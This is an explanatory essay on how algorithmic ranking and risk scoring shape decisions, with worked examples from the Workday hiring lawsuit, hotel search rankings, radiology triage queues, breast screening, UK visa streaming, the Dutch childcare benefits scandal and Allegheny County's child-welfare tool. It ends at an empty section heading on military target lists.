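Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and says every application failed. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence at an early stage of the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She held that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has given it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law had argued for the same view (*Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*).

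Lin compared Workday with a spreadsheet maker, which takes no part in the choice when an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools do take part, because they use machine learning to recommend some applicants and reject others. At the hearing, Lin also raised a hypothetical supplier that secretly programs its tool to remove graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know about this would not be guilty of intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the supplier could be.

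Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination for lack of evidence of intent. She allowed his disparate impact claim to proceed, which requires a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. At this stage she had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true.

Lin found the 100 rejections persuasive, but their weight as evidence depends on how competitive the jobs were. If each application had an independent 10% chance of an interview, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. At 2%, as in the example of ten interviews for 500 applicants, it would be about 13%. The timing of one rejection is stronger evidence of automated screening. Mobley applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, so a person is unlikely to have read the application. But a knock-out question written by the employer could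 have produced the same email, and under Lin's reasoning Workday would then be no more responsible than the maker of the spreadsheet.

In 2025 Workday argued that it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically, and that an applicant labelled "low" could count as someone Workday had not recommended. She also held that people over 40 could seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they would have got the job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. This suits rankings, because an applicant near the bottom can rarely prove what would have happened if they had ranked higher. Lin preliminarily allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim together. According to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), by the plaintiffs'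 lawyers at Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, the deadline to join was 7 March 2026 and more than 15,000 people joined.

Workday and the applicants suing it each won a ruling in June 2026. Law360 reported that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because lawyer-client confidentiality protects it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that three weeks later, Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a stand-in for disability. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday said that its technology looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions.

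On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of applicants nationwide. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday's main points are:

- Employers choose whether to turn on each feature and how to set it up, and their own recruiters decide whom to reject.
- The three disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data, so they are not a single practice.
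- There is no evidence that the software ever scored most of the people who joined.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

Workday adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. The second group is a useful baseline, but most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so the pattern would look much the same if the software were biased. A better test would compare how applicants over 40 did, relative to younger ones, at the 112 employers and at the others. The missing ages are an obstacle, although Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties could estimate age from details such as graduation year.

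The argument about missing scores is the strongest of these. If fewer than one in five of the employers had turned a feature on, many of the plaintiffs' applications may have been rejected without Workday's AI playing any part. The argument that recruiters make every decision is weaker. A recruiter who opens only "strong" applications has chosen a way of working, but has not made a decision about each applicant marked "low". Those applicants are rejected because of both the recruiter's choice and Workday's label, just as the applicant in eighth place was excluded by both the shorter shortlist and the scores. How often this happened depends on which applications recruiters opened, so it can't be measured by counting formal rejections. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

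## Ranking and queues: influence through order and delay

Employers seldom know how far down a ranked list their recruiters read, but shopping and travel websites record every click. In *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026), the click rate falls from 16.5% for the first product to 4.0% for the tenth. This might suggest that moving a product from tenth place to first makes people about four times as likely to click on it.

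### Separating position from quality

The trouble with this comparison is that websites try to put the best products first, and people would click on better products more often wherever they appeared. A simple model separates the two influences:

chance of being chosen = chance of being examined × chance of being chosen once examined.

A product's click rate depends on both its position and the product itself, and click records alone can't separate the two effects. The first product's click rate is 4.1 times the tenth's. If people who see both products like the first one twice as much, position accounts for a factor of only about two. If they like it 4.1 times as much, position accounts for none of the difference.

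Shuffling the results solves this problem by giving every position items of the same average quality, so any remaining difference in click rates must come from position.

An experiment that changes something other than the order doesn't show whether position itself affects choices. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform for one-off shifts. The researchers varied which jobs the platform recommended but did not randomise their order. Workers were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth job as a favourite than the first. The researchers decline to call this an effect of position, because the jobs at the top also differed from those further down.

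Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia from an eight-month period in *The Power of Rankings*, a dissertation that became a journal article in 2018. In about a third of the searches, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, and people still clicked more often near the top. After adjusting for differences between hotels, the click rate for the first five positions was 6.2 percentage points higher than for position 21 and below, a large gap given that the average hotel had a click rate of about 4.4%. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20.

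Once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. About 6.7% of clicks in the shuffled lists led to a booking, and based on Ursu's estimates, that rate is unlikely to have differed by more than about 0.6 percentage points between the top five positions and the lowest ones. Order therefore affected bookings by changing which hotels people looked at. People don't seem to have anchored on the order and thought better of a hotel because it was near the top.

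In Expedia's normal order, people who clicked on a hotel near the top were more likely to book it because Expedia put better hotels there. An analyst with only those data could have wrongly concluded that a high position persuades people to book.

Ursu also investigated why people click less on hotels further down the list. They might not want to make the effort to keep looking, or they might assume that the site puts worse hotels lower. Expedia often put an advertisement in the fifth slot, which moved the fifth hotel to the sixth slot without changing its rank among the hotels. That hotel's click rate fell by about two percentage points. This suggests that effort matters even when people have no new reason to doubt the hotel's quality. However, the result was only borderline significant, and some people may have clicked on the advertisement instead.

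In the dissertation, Ursu estimates that each step down the page deters people, on average, as much as an extra cost of $2.64. Earlier studies without random ordering produced estimates as high as $35. Ursu's data include only searches with at least one click, so they exclude people who looked at a shuffled page and left without clicking.

More recently, researchers have shuffled search results to study whether shops favour their own brands. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) used imitation Amazon and Flipkart sites, some with the original order of results and some with a random one. Participants ran at least eight searches and put at least one product from each in a basket. If they pick the shop's own brands more often from the original page than from the shuffled one, the shop's placement must be responsible. Like the agency in Romer and Rosenthal's model,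 a shop that ranks its own products has an interest in the outcome.

### When a low rank amounts to exclusion

Suppose the hiring manager receives a ranking of all 500 applicants and reads from the top. After each application, the manager has a 98% chance of going on to the next, so the chance that they read the application in position r is 0.98ʳ⁻¹. On average, the manager will read 50 applications and, if they invite one in five of those applicants, hold ten interviews.

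| Position | Chance that the manager reads the application | Chance of an interview for a typical applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 37% | 7% |
| 100 | 14% | 3% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 0.05% |

The applicant in 300th place is still on the list, but the manager will read that application in only about one of every 420 such rankings. Being an excellent candidate doesn't help much, because the chance of being invited can't exceed the chance of being read. An applicant in 81st place whom the manager would certainly invite after reading the application has a slightly lower chance of an interview than a typical applicant in first place.

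No particular rank marks the point where a low place becomes exclusion, but a random draw gives a useful comparison. If the manager read 50 of the 500 applications at random, each applicant would have a 10% chance of being read. The ranking gives the 386 applicants from 115th place down a lower chance than that. For the 272 from 229th place down, the chance is below 1%. On average, the manager reads about half an application from this whole group, so for them the ranking has nearly the same effect as a shortlist that leaves them out.

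These figures depend on how readily the manager stops reading. A manager who has to account for every application will read further than someone looking for a hotel, so Ursu's results may overstate the effect of position on officials. Readers can also change the order. On a travel site similar to Expedia, people sorted or filtered the results in about 32% of searches. But in 67% of searches they considered only the first page, so a hotel could lose most of its audience by slipping one place, from the bottom of the first page to the top of the second.

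### How priority changes waiting times

In a queue, staff mean to reach every case, and rank determines when. Suppose scans arrive at a hospital at an average rate of 9 an hour and one radiologist can read 10 an hour. If both the arrivals and the reading times vary at random, in the way that standard queueing models assume, scans wait an average of 54 minutes before the radiologist starts on them. The formula is

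wait = ρ ÷ (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour, μ is the number the radiologist can read per hour, and ρ = λ/μ is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. Here the wait is 0.9 ÷ (10 − 9) = 0.9 hours. It is long, even though the radiologist is fast enough on average, because time lost when no scans are waiting can't be used later when several arrive together.

Now suppose software flags 20% of the scans as urgent. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand, then reads any urgent scans before the others. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for queues of this kind with any number of priority levels. With two levels and equal reading times, they reduce to

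urgent wait = R ÷ (1 − ρᵤ)

other wait = urgent wait ÷ (1 − ρ).

R is the average time until the radiologist finishes the current scan. The radiologist is busy 90% of the time, and under this model a scan in progress takes another 6 minutes on average, so R is 5.4 minutes. ρᵤ is the share of the radiologist's time spent on urgent scans, here 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.18.

The first formula holds because an urgent scan waits for the current scan and any urgent scans already in the queue. If the urgent wait is W, the current scan adds R and the queued urgent scans add ρᵤW, so W = R + ρᵤW. Solving this gives 5.4 ÷ 0.82, or 6.6 minutes. Other scans must also wait for the ordinary scans ahead of them and any urgent ones that arrive in the meantime. Their wait is 6.6 ÷ 0.1, or about 66 minutes.

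| Arrivals per hour | Everyone, without priority | Urgent scans | Other scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 141 minutes |
| 11 | Grows without limit | 7.7 minutes | Grows without limit |

The software doesn't make the radiologist faster. At 9 arrivals an hour, the average wait across all scans is still 54 minutes, because the 47 minutes saved on each urgent scan are offset by the 12 minutes added to each of four others. If the radiologist interrupted non-urgent scans whenever an urgent one arrived, urgent scans would wait 1.3 minutes and the others 67.

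This looks like a good trade if the flags are right, but most of these products look for a single disease, according to Mastrianni and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A patient with a different emergency joins the slower queue and waits longer than before the hospital bought the software, as does a patient whose disease the software misses. Mastrianni and colleagues found that 12 FDA-cleared products for detecting a blocked artery in the brain caught 92% of cases on average. In this queue, the other 8% of those patients would wait 66 minutes instead of 54.

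A hospital can add detectors for more diseases, but each one increases the share of scans that get priority. If software flagged half of the scans, the flagged ones would wait about 10 minutes and the rest 98. The hospital would also have to decide whether all urgent scans share one queue or some diseases go ahead of others. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking the diseases generally saves more time for patients with the top-ranked ones but makes patients with other time-sensitive conditions wait longer.

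The table also shows that priority matters little when the department is quiet. Using more elaborate models, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) likewise find in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that the software helps most when a department is busy and short of staff.

Hospital data support this. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs, taken before and after one hospital began using triage software. For patients who did have clots, the average time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes in working hours. At nights and weekends, when fewer scans arrived, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a change that could easily be due to chance. The queueing model had predicted savings of about 30 minutes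 in working hours and 2 minutes at nights and weekends.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The researchers also had to drop 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original total, because staff had entered scan completion times later than the report. They measured the time saved for patients with clots but not the delay for everyone else. That delay was probably tiny, since their figures imply that the software flagged only about 0.5% of everything these radiologists read. Saving 22 minutes on each flagged scan would delay each of the others by about six seconds.

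### When more cases arrive than staff can handle

At 11 arrivals an hour, the radiologist can no longer keep up. Urgent scans are hardly affected, because only 2.2 arrive an hour and the radiologist always takes them first. That leaves time for 7.8 of the 8.8 other scans. The backlog therefore grows by one scan an hour, or 168 a week, but the hospital would seem to be coping well if it reported only its urgent waiting times.

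If the other scans are read in order of arrival, the radiologist will eventually get to each one. But a scan that arrives after a week will wait about 22 hours, and one that arrives after a year will wait about 47 days. By then the patient may have recovered, gone elsewhere or died.

The result is harsher if the software ranks every scan by score instead of sorting them into two groups, because new scans with higher scores keep overtaking those at the bottom. The radiologist can read 10 of every 11 scans, so in the long run the lowest-scoring 9% are never read. The queue now has a cut-off that nobody chose, and it works like a shortlist whose length depends on capacity. Without the software, the backlog would grow just as fast, but everyone would share the delay.

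Real backlogs stop growing when people give up or managers find more staff, but delay can make a right worthless long before then. *An inspection of administrative reviews*, a report by the UK's independent inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI), covers requests for the Home Office to check a visa refusal for mistakes. The inspectors found that these checks now take so long that they are no longer an efficient and effective remedy, even when they correct a mistake. No algorithm was involved, but one that put some requests at the back of the queue could do the same harm without rejecting any.

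### One radiologist or two

A score can also determine how much attention a case gets. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which takes a lot of staff time although most women screened do not have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas.

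Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the results on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram, either before the next screening or within two years of the last screening.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
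| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The data rule out an increase of more than about 18%, so the trial met its goal of showing that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI.

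The radiologists in the AI group must have found the extra cancers mainly because of the scores and marks they saw and the instruction to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The choice of which mammograms got a second reader can't explain the difference, because no score entitled a woman to more than the two readers that everyone in the other group had, and most women in the AI group had only one.

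Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they showed radiologists the AI's risk scores to bias them deliberately. They expected the radiologists to become more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of low-risk ones. But the radiologists didn't automatically call back the women with the highest scores. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 490 in the AI group had scores in the highest category. The radiologists called back only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer.

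Selecting which mammograms got a second reading accounted for most of the saving in work and probably led to few missed cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, removing the second reader for everyone in the AI group would have meant missing about 23 cancers. But only 15% of the cancers found among the first 80,000 women had scores below 10. If the extra cancers that second readers find follow the same pattern, removing the second reader only for those scores would have meant missing three or four.

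Interval cancers are a reason for caution about this estimate. In earlier studies, only about 45% of them had a score of 10 at the previous screening, so most would have had a single reader under the trial's rules. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of the software gives the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but still to only 44.5% of interval cancers.

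The rise in the share of cancers found by screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, also needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in total in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers similar in both groups. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other 65 may have been caught unusually early, which would be a benefit, and some might never have caused harm. Results from the women's next screenings should help distinguish between these two possibilities.

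Another trial better separates the effect of attention from the effect of advice. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how researchers approached women whose mammogram looked clear but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. Those who agreed were randomly assigned to an extra MRI scan or to none. Both groups had high scores, so a difference in cancers found shows what the extra scan adds. The trial can't show what women below the cut-off would have gained from a scan.

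### Red, amber and green visa applications

From 2015 to August 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the tool rated each application red, amber or green. Caseworkers were meant to spend more time on red applications, and had to justify approving one to a more senior officer. The tool automatically rated applicants red if their nationality was on a certain list. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

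The Home Office defended the tool as a way of allocating applications, since caseworkers made every formal decision. But the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove argued that the ratings influenced those decisions, because a caseworker who sees a red rating will give more weight to evidence against the applicant.

The difference of 51 percentage points doesn't show how much the ratings influenced caseworkers, just as click rates don't show the effect of position. If the tool was at all accurate, weaker applications got red ratings, and caseworkers would have refused more of them anyway. The ratings could in principle have caused all of the difference, or none of it. To measure their effect, the Home Office would have had to assign some ratings at random, as Expedia did with the order of its hotels.

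According to EIN, an immigration law information service, official inspectors concluded in 2017 that caseworkers did not refuse red applications automatically and were comfortable recommending a visa after checking the evidence. But the inspectors were concerned about daily targets combined with grant rates close to 100%, presumably for green applications. The tool's largest effect may therefore have been on people whom caseworkers approved with little scrutiny. UK Human Rights Blog adds that Foxglove cited the inspectors' description of the tool as a "de facto decision-making tool".

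The rules also made a red application more work to approve than to refuse, because a caseworker could refuse it alone but needed to persuade a senior officer to approve it. Some caseworkers would have chosen the easier option, so the rule would probably have raised refusals in borderline cases even if caseworkers had ignored the colour itself.

Another problem was that refusals counted as "adverse events", which could put a nationality on the list or keep it there. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries don't qualify for a visa. Applicants from the first country go into the red stream, where caseworkers look closely and detect 80% of those who don't qualify. Applicants from the second go into the green stream, where caseworkers detect 5%. Caseworkers will therefore refuse 8% of applicants from the first country and 0.5% from the second. The first country now looks 16 times as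 risky, although the same share of applicants from each country don't qualify and caseworkers haven't wrongly refused anyone. If the Home Office uses these refusals to update the list, the first country will stay on it.

Radiologists in the MASAI trial also saw a risk score that was expected to affect their judgement. But a radiologist who calls a woman back soon learns from further tests whether she has cancer, while a caseworker who refuses a visa never finds out whether the applicant would have kept to its terms. Nothing therefore corrects caseworkers who are too suspicious.

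The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but stopped using it on 7 August 2020, before a court could hear the case. It said it would ignore nationality while it redesigned the process. It still sorts visa applications with software, now called the Complexity Application Routing Solution. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, based on work from 2025, reports that inspectors agreed the software makes the system more efficient, and that the Home Office maintains it is not a decision-making tool. The Home Office could test that claim by sending a small random sample of applications down a different route and comparing approval rates.

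## What human review can and cannot correct

The Home Office and DWP both defend their tools by saying that a person makes every decision. Review by a person does protect people, but mainly against one kind of error. The argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers see only the cases that the algorithm selects.
2. They can reject a selection if they find that it is wrong.
3. They cannot act on a case that they never see.
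4. So every case they finally act on is one that the algorithm selected.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The algorithm flags 200 claims, and 20 of these are fraudulent.

| Review of the 200 flagged claims | Honest claims refused | Fraudulent claims refused | Fraudulent claims paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, and the office refuses them all | 180 | 20 | 80 |
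| The reviewer recognises half of the honest claims | 90 | 20 | 80 |
| The reviewer makes no mistakes | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| The reviewer clears every honest claim and a quarter of the fraudulent ones | 0 | 15 | 85 |

Reviewers can save all 180 honest claimants from a refusal, but they can't find any of the 80 fraudulent claims that the algorithm missed, and a lenient reviewer lets more fraud through.

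Human review can correct most of the harm when being selected is a burden, as in a fraud check, because the reviewer sees the files of the honest claimants who were flagged. When being selected is an opportunity, such as a place on a shortlist, reviewing the list more carefully does not help the people left off it.

### Exceptions

Cases can also reach reviewers without being flagged by the algorithm. Benefits offices receive tip-offs, and Amsterdam's staff could send an unflagged application to investigators if something in it worried them. DWP mixes some randomly chosen low-risk requests into the cases its employees review. Suppose the office in the example keeps 40 of its 200 reviews for tip-offs, and half of the tip-offs are correct. It will find 20 fraudulent claims that way and, at the same 10% precision, 16 among the remaining 160 flagged claims. More than half of its refusals would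 then come from tip-offs, if the two sources don't overlap. But tip-offs are biased too, because they depend on whom neighbours and employers choose to report.

Appeals are of limited help in correcting errors. Claimants appeal against refusals, not payments, so appeals let an office correct false positives but don't help it find false negatives. A rejected job applicant does have a reason to complain about being left out, but often can't tell whether software or a person was responsible.

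Reviewers can correct false positives only if they have relevant information, enough time, a reasonable standard to apply and the authority to reject what the algorithm selected. Their decisions can also affect later selections if designers use them to train the next version of the model. This training may correct the model's mistakes or reinforce the reviewers' mistakes.

### What an override rate shows

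Organisations sometimes cite the override rate, the share of selections that reviewers reject, as evidence of how well review works, but the same rate can have very different causes.

| Correct selections out of 100 | What the reviewer does | Override rate | Wrong selections that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98 | Finds every mistake | 2% | 0 |
| 60 | Finds one mistake in 20 | 2% | 38 |
| 60 | Finds every mistake | 40% | 0 |
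| 20 | Finds half of the mistakes | 40% | 40 |
| 60 | Rejects 40 cases at random | 40% | 24 |

A rate of 2% can mean an excellent model or a reviewer who approves nearly everything. A rate of 40% can mean careful review, a poor model or a reviewer who is guessing. In general,

override rate = (1 − p)c + pm,

where p is the share of selections that are correct, c is the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong one, and m is the chance that they reject a correct one. The rate alone can't reveal three unknown quantities. To judge the reviewer, an organisation has to measure c and m separately, using cases where it knows the right answer. Even then it learns nothing about the cases that the algorithm passed over.

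### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to return some of the money. In 2013, the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to choose which new applications and changes its staff would check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the scandal that followed. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some of them lost their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

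The Dutch tax authority's model compared each childcare benefit application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had capacity for, while low-scoring ones went through automatically. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax authority told the regulator that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it.

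DWP also doesn't show its reviewers the reasons for the model's ratings, but it includes random low-risk cases among those they review, which gives them a reason not to assume that a case is suspect. Dutch officials received cases because the model had rated them high risk, so they had reason to suspect an applicant but could not check the basis for the rating.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model used it from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and ruled this discriminatory. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for breaching privacy law in the affair.

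Officials could not have undone this discrimination by judging each file correctly. Suppose 10% of applications contain a fault, whether or not the parents are Dutch and whether or not the model selects them. If the model selects 2% of Dutch applicants and 4% of non-Dutch applicants, officials who make no mistakes will penalise 0.2% of Dutch applicants and 0.4% of non-Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch parents will be twice as likely to be penalised, even though every penalty is correct.

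Officials also applied the law strictly until October 2019, according to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits. If some information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, an official could treat the whole claim as unjustified and stop the benefit or reclaim all of it. Amnesty International adds that the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. The authority also presumed that parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and denied them the right to repay in instalments.

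A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases and left it unchanged or raised it in the others. According to an earlier letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), they raised it for nearly 6,000 applications.

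The 60–70% figure includes claims that officials rejected under a standard the government later called too strict, which made the model look more accurate. The officials' conclusions also became new examples of incorrect applications for training the model, which led it to flag more cases of the same kind. An auditor who saw only these figures might still have concluded that the model was fairly accurate and that officials were willing to disagree with it.

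Few people used the formal routes for correcting mistakes. Claimants filed about 3,700 objections, or one for every 25 selected applications. In the study's sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model, 67 parents had objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them had succeeded. The sample did not reflect the usual mix of outcomes, so this success rate may not apply more widely, but it suggests that many parents who never objected could have won.

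Officials also extended the effect of the model's selections. After 233 of those 600 reviews, they marked the parent for "different treatment", which sent every later application or change to an official regardless of its score. They did the same in 186 of 600 cases another method had selected. The mark seldom led to new requests for evidence, but it meant one selection could lead to several more reviews.

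### What the model caused and what the law caused

The strict standard applied no matter how a case had been selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 that the authority had checked because the benefit was large. In each group, researchers had picked 100 of the files because the parents were recognised victims of the scandal. Among the other 500 parents in each group, 146 in the model group and 145 in the large-benefit group were victims.

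The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of evidence, but they often skipped this safeguard in both groups. Among parents who had not fully answered the first letter, only 71 of 221 in the model group and 14 of 197 in the other group received a reminder.

The study is good evidence that officials did not treat people more harshly because the model had selected them. It can't show whether cases the model selected were more likely to end in a cut, because the researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of files with each outcome. They also did not judge whether the individual decisions were right.

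The model seems to have selected only a minority of the victims. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected were later recognised as victims, while Amnesty International reports that 19,000 parents had already received compensation by June 2021. Many of the others were investigated because they used a childcare provider that the authority suspected of organising fraud. Those investigations mostly did not depend on the model, but the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) describes one of the exceptions, prompted partly by risk scores, in which officials investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them.

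A parent's risk of an unjust penalty was the chance of being selected multiplied by the chance that an official would then impose one. The model affected the chance of selection, while the law and how officials enforced it determined the chance of a penalty after that. If the authority had applied a proportionate standard, the same selections would have led to much smaller corrections. If it had kept its strict standard but selected the same number of cases at random, it would still have harmed families, though not the same ones. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were common among those the model selected, and random selection would probably have spread the harm more evenly.

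### Allegheny County, where staff see every case

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, consider reports whatever score an algorithm gives them. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a score from 1 to 20 for nearly every report, based on public records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

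After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen, to test whether workers noticed the mistakes. Most of the errors were small. The study left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those.

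| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
| --- | --- |
| All reports, both before and after the launch | About 45% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Lowest scores shown | About 30% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, which was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, which was too low | Almost 60% |

Workers were good at finding cases that the tool had underrated. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they chose to investigate about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They weren't just being cautious, because among the reports with scores of 11–15 that they sent for investigation, the county later provided services in more than half of those scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

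The workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They rejected 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones, a modest difference. Some of the mistaken labels may have belonged to children whose correct score was only just below 18, so an investigation could still have been reasonable. But for scores below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that workers discounted overestimates. Reviewers who see only flagged cases have the opposite problem, because they can correct overestimates but not underestimates.

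The tool still changed which families the county investigated. Before the launch, workers investigated 58% of the reports that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Since the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, they must have investigated other families less often.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers noticed the mistakes because they could hear what the caller reported and look at the original records. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might be less able to manage without it.

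Later research found that workers also corrected some of the tool's racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran an earlier analysis with updated county data and confirmed that the tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did. However, workers may sometimes disagree with the tool because they distrust it in general, not because they have found a particular mistake. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study in which workers knew little about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of trying to understand it.

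### How reviewers use a few minutes

The February 2026 version of *Better Together?* reports a randomised trial in another American county, which provides stronger evidence on whether such a tool helps. Teams of about five child-protection workers had only minutes to decide on each report. For a random selection of the trial's 4,681 cases, they could also consult a risk score, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions.

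Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although those teams did not order more investigations overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some searching through family histories, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Someone who measured only how often the teams followed the score might have concluded that it was useless.

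The teams also did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone, according to an estimate from the trial data. The trial could not test this directly because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide.

Reviewers who see every case may still follow the algorithm's recommendations. In the 2025 hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants could see every candidate but had less than 50 seconds per CV, and they usually followed even severely biased recommendations. Unlike the child-protection teams, they worked alone and had no information about the candidates beyond the CVs. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether these conditions explain the contrast, and neither included reviewers who saw only flagged cases.

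### Military target lists

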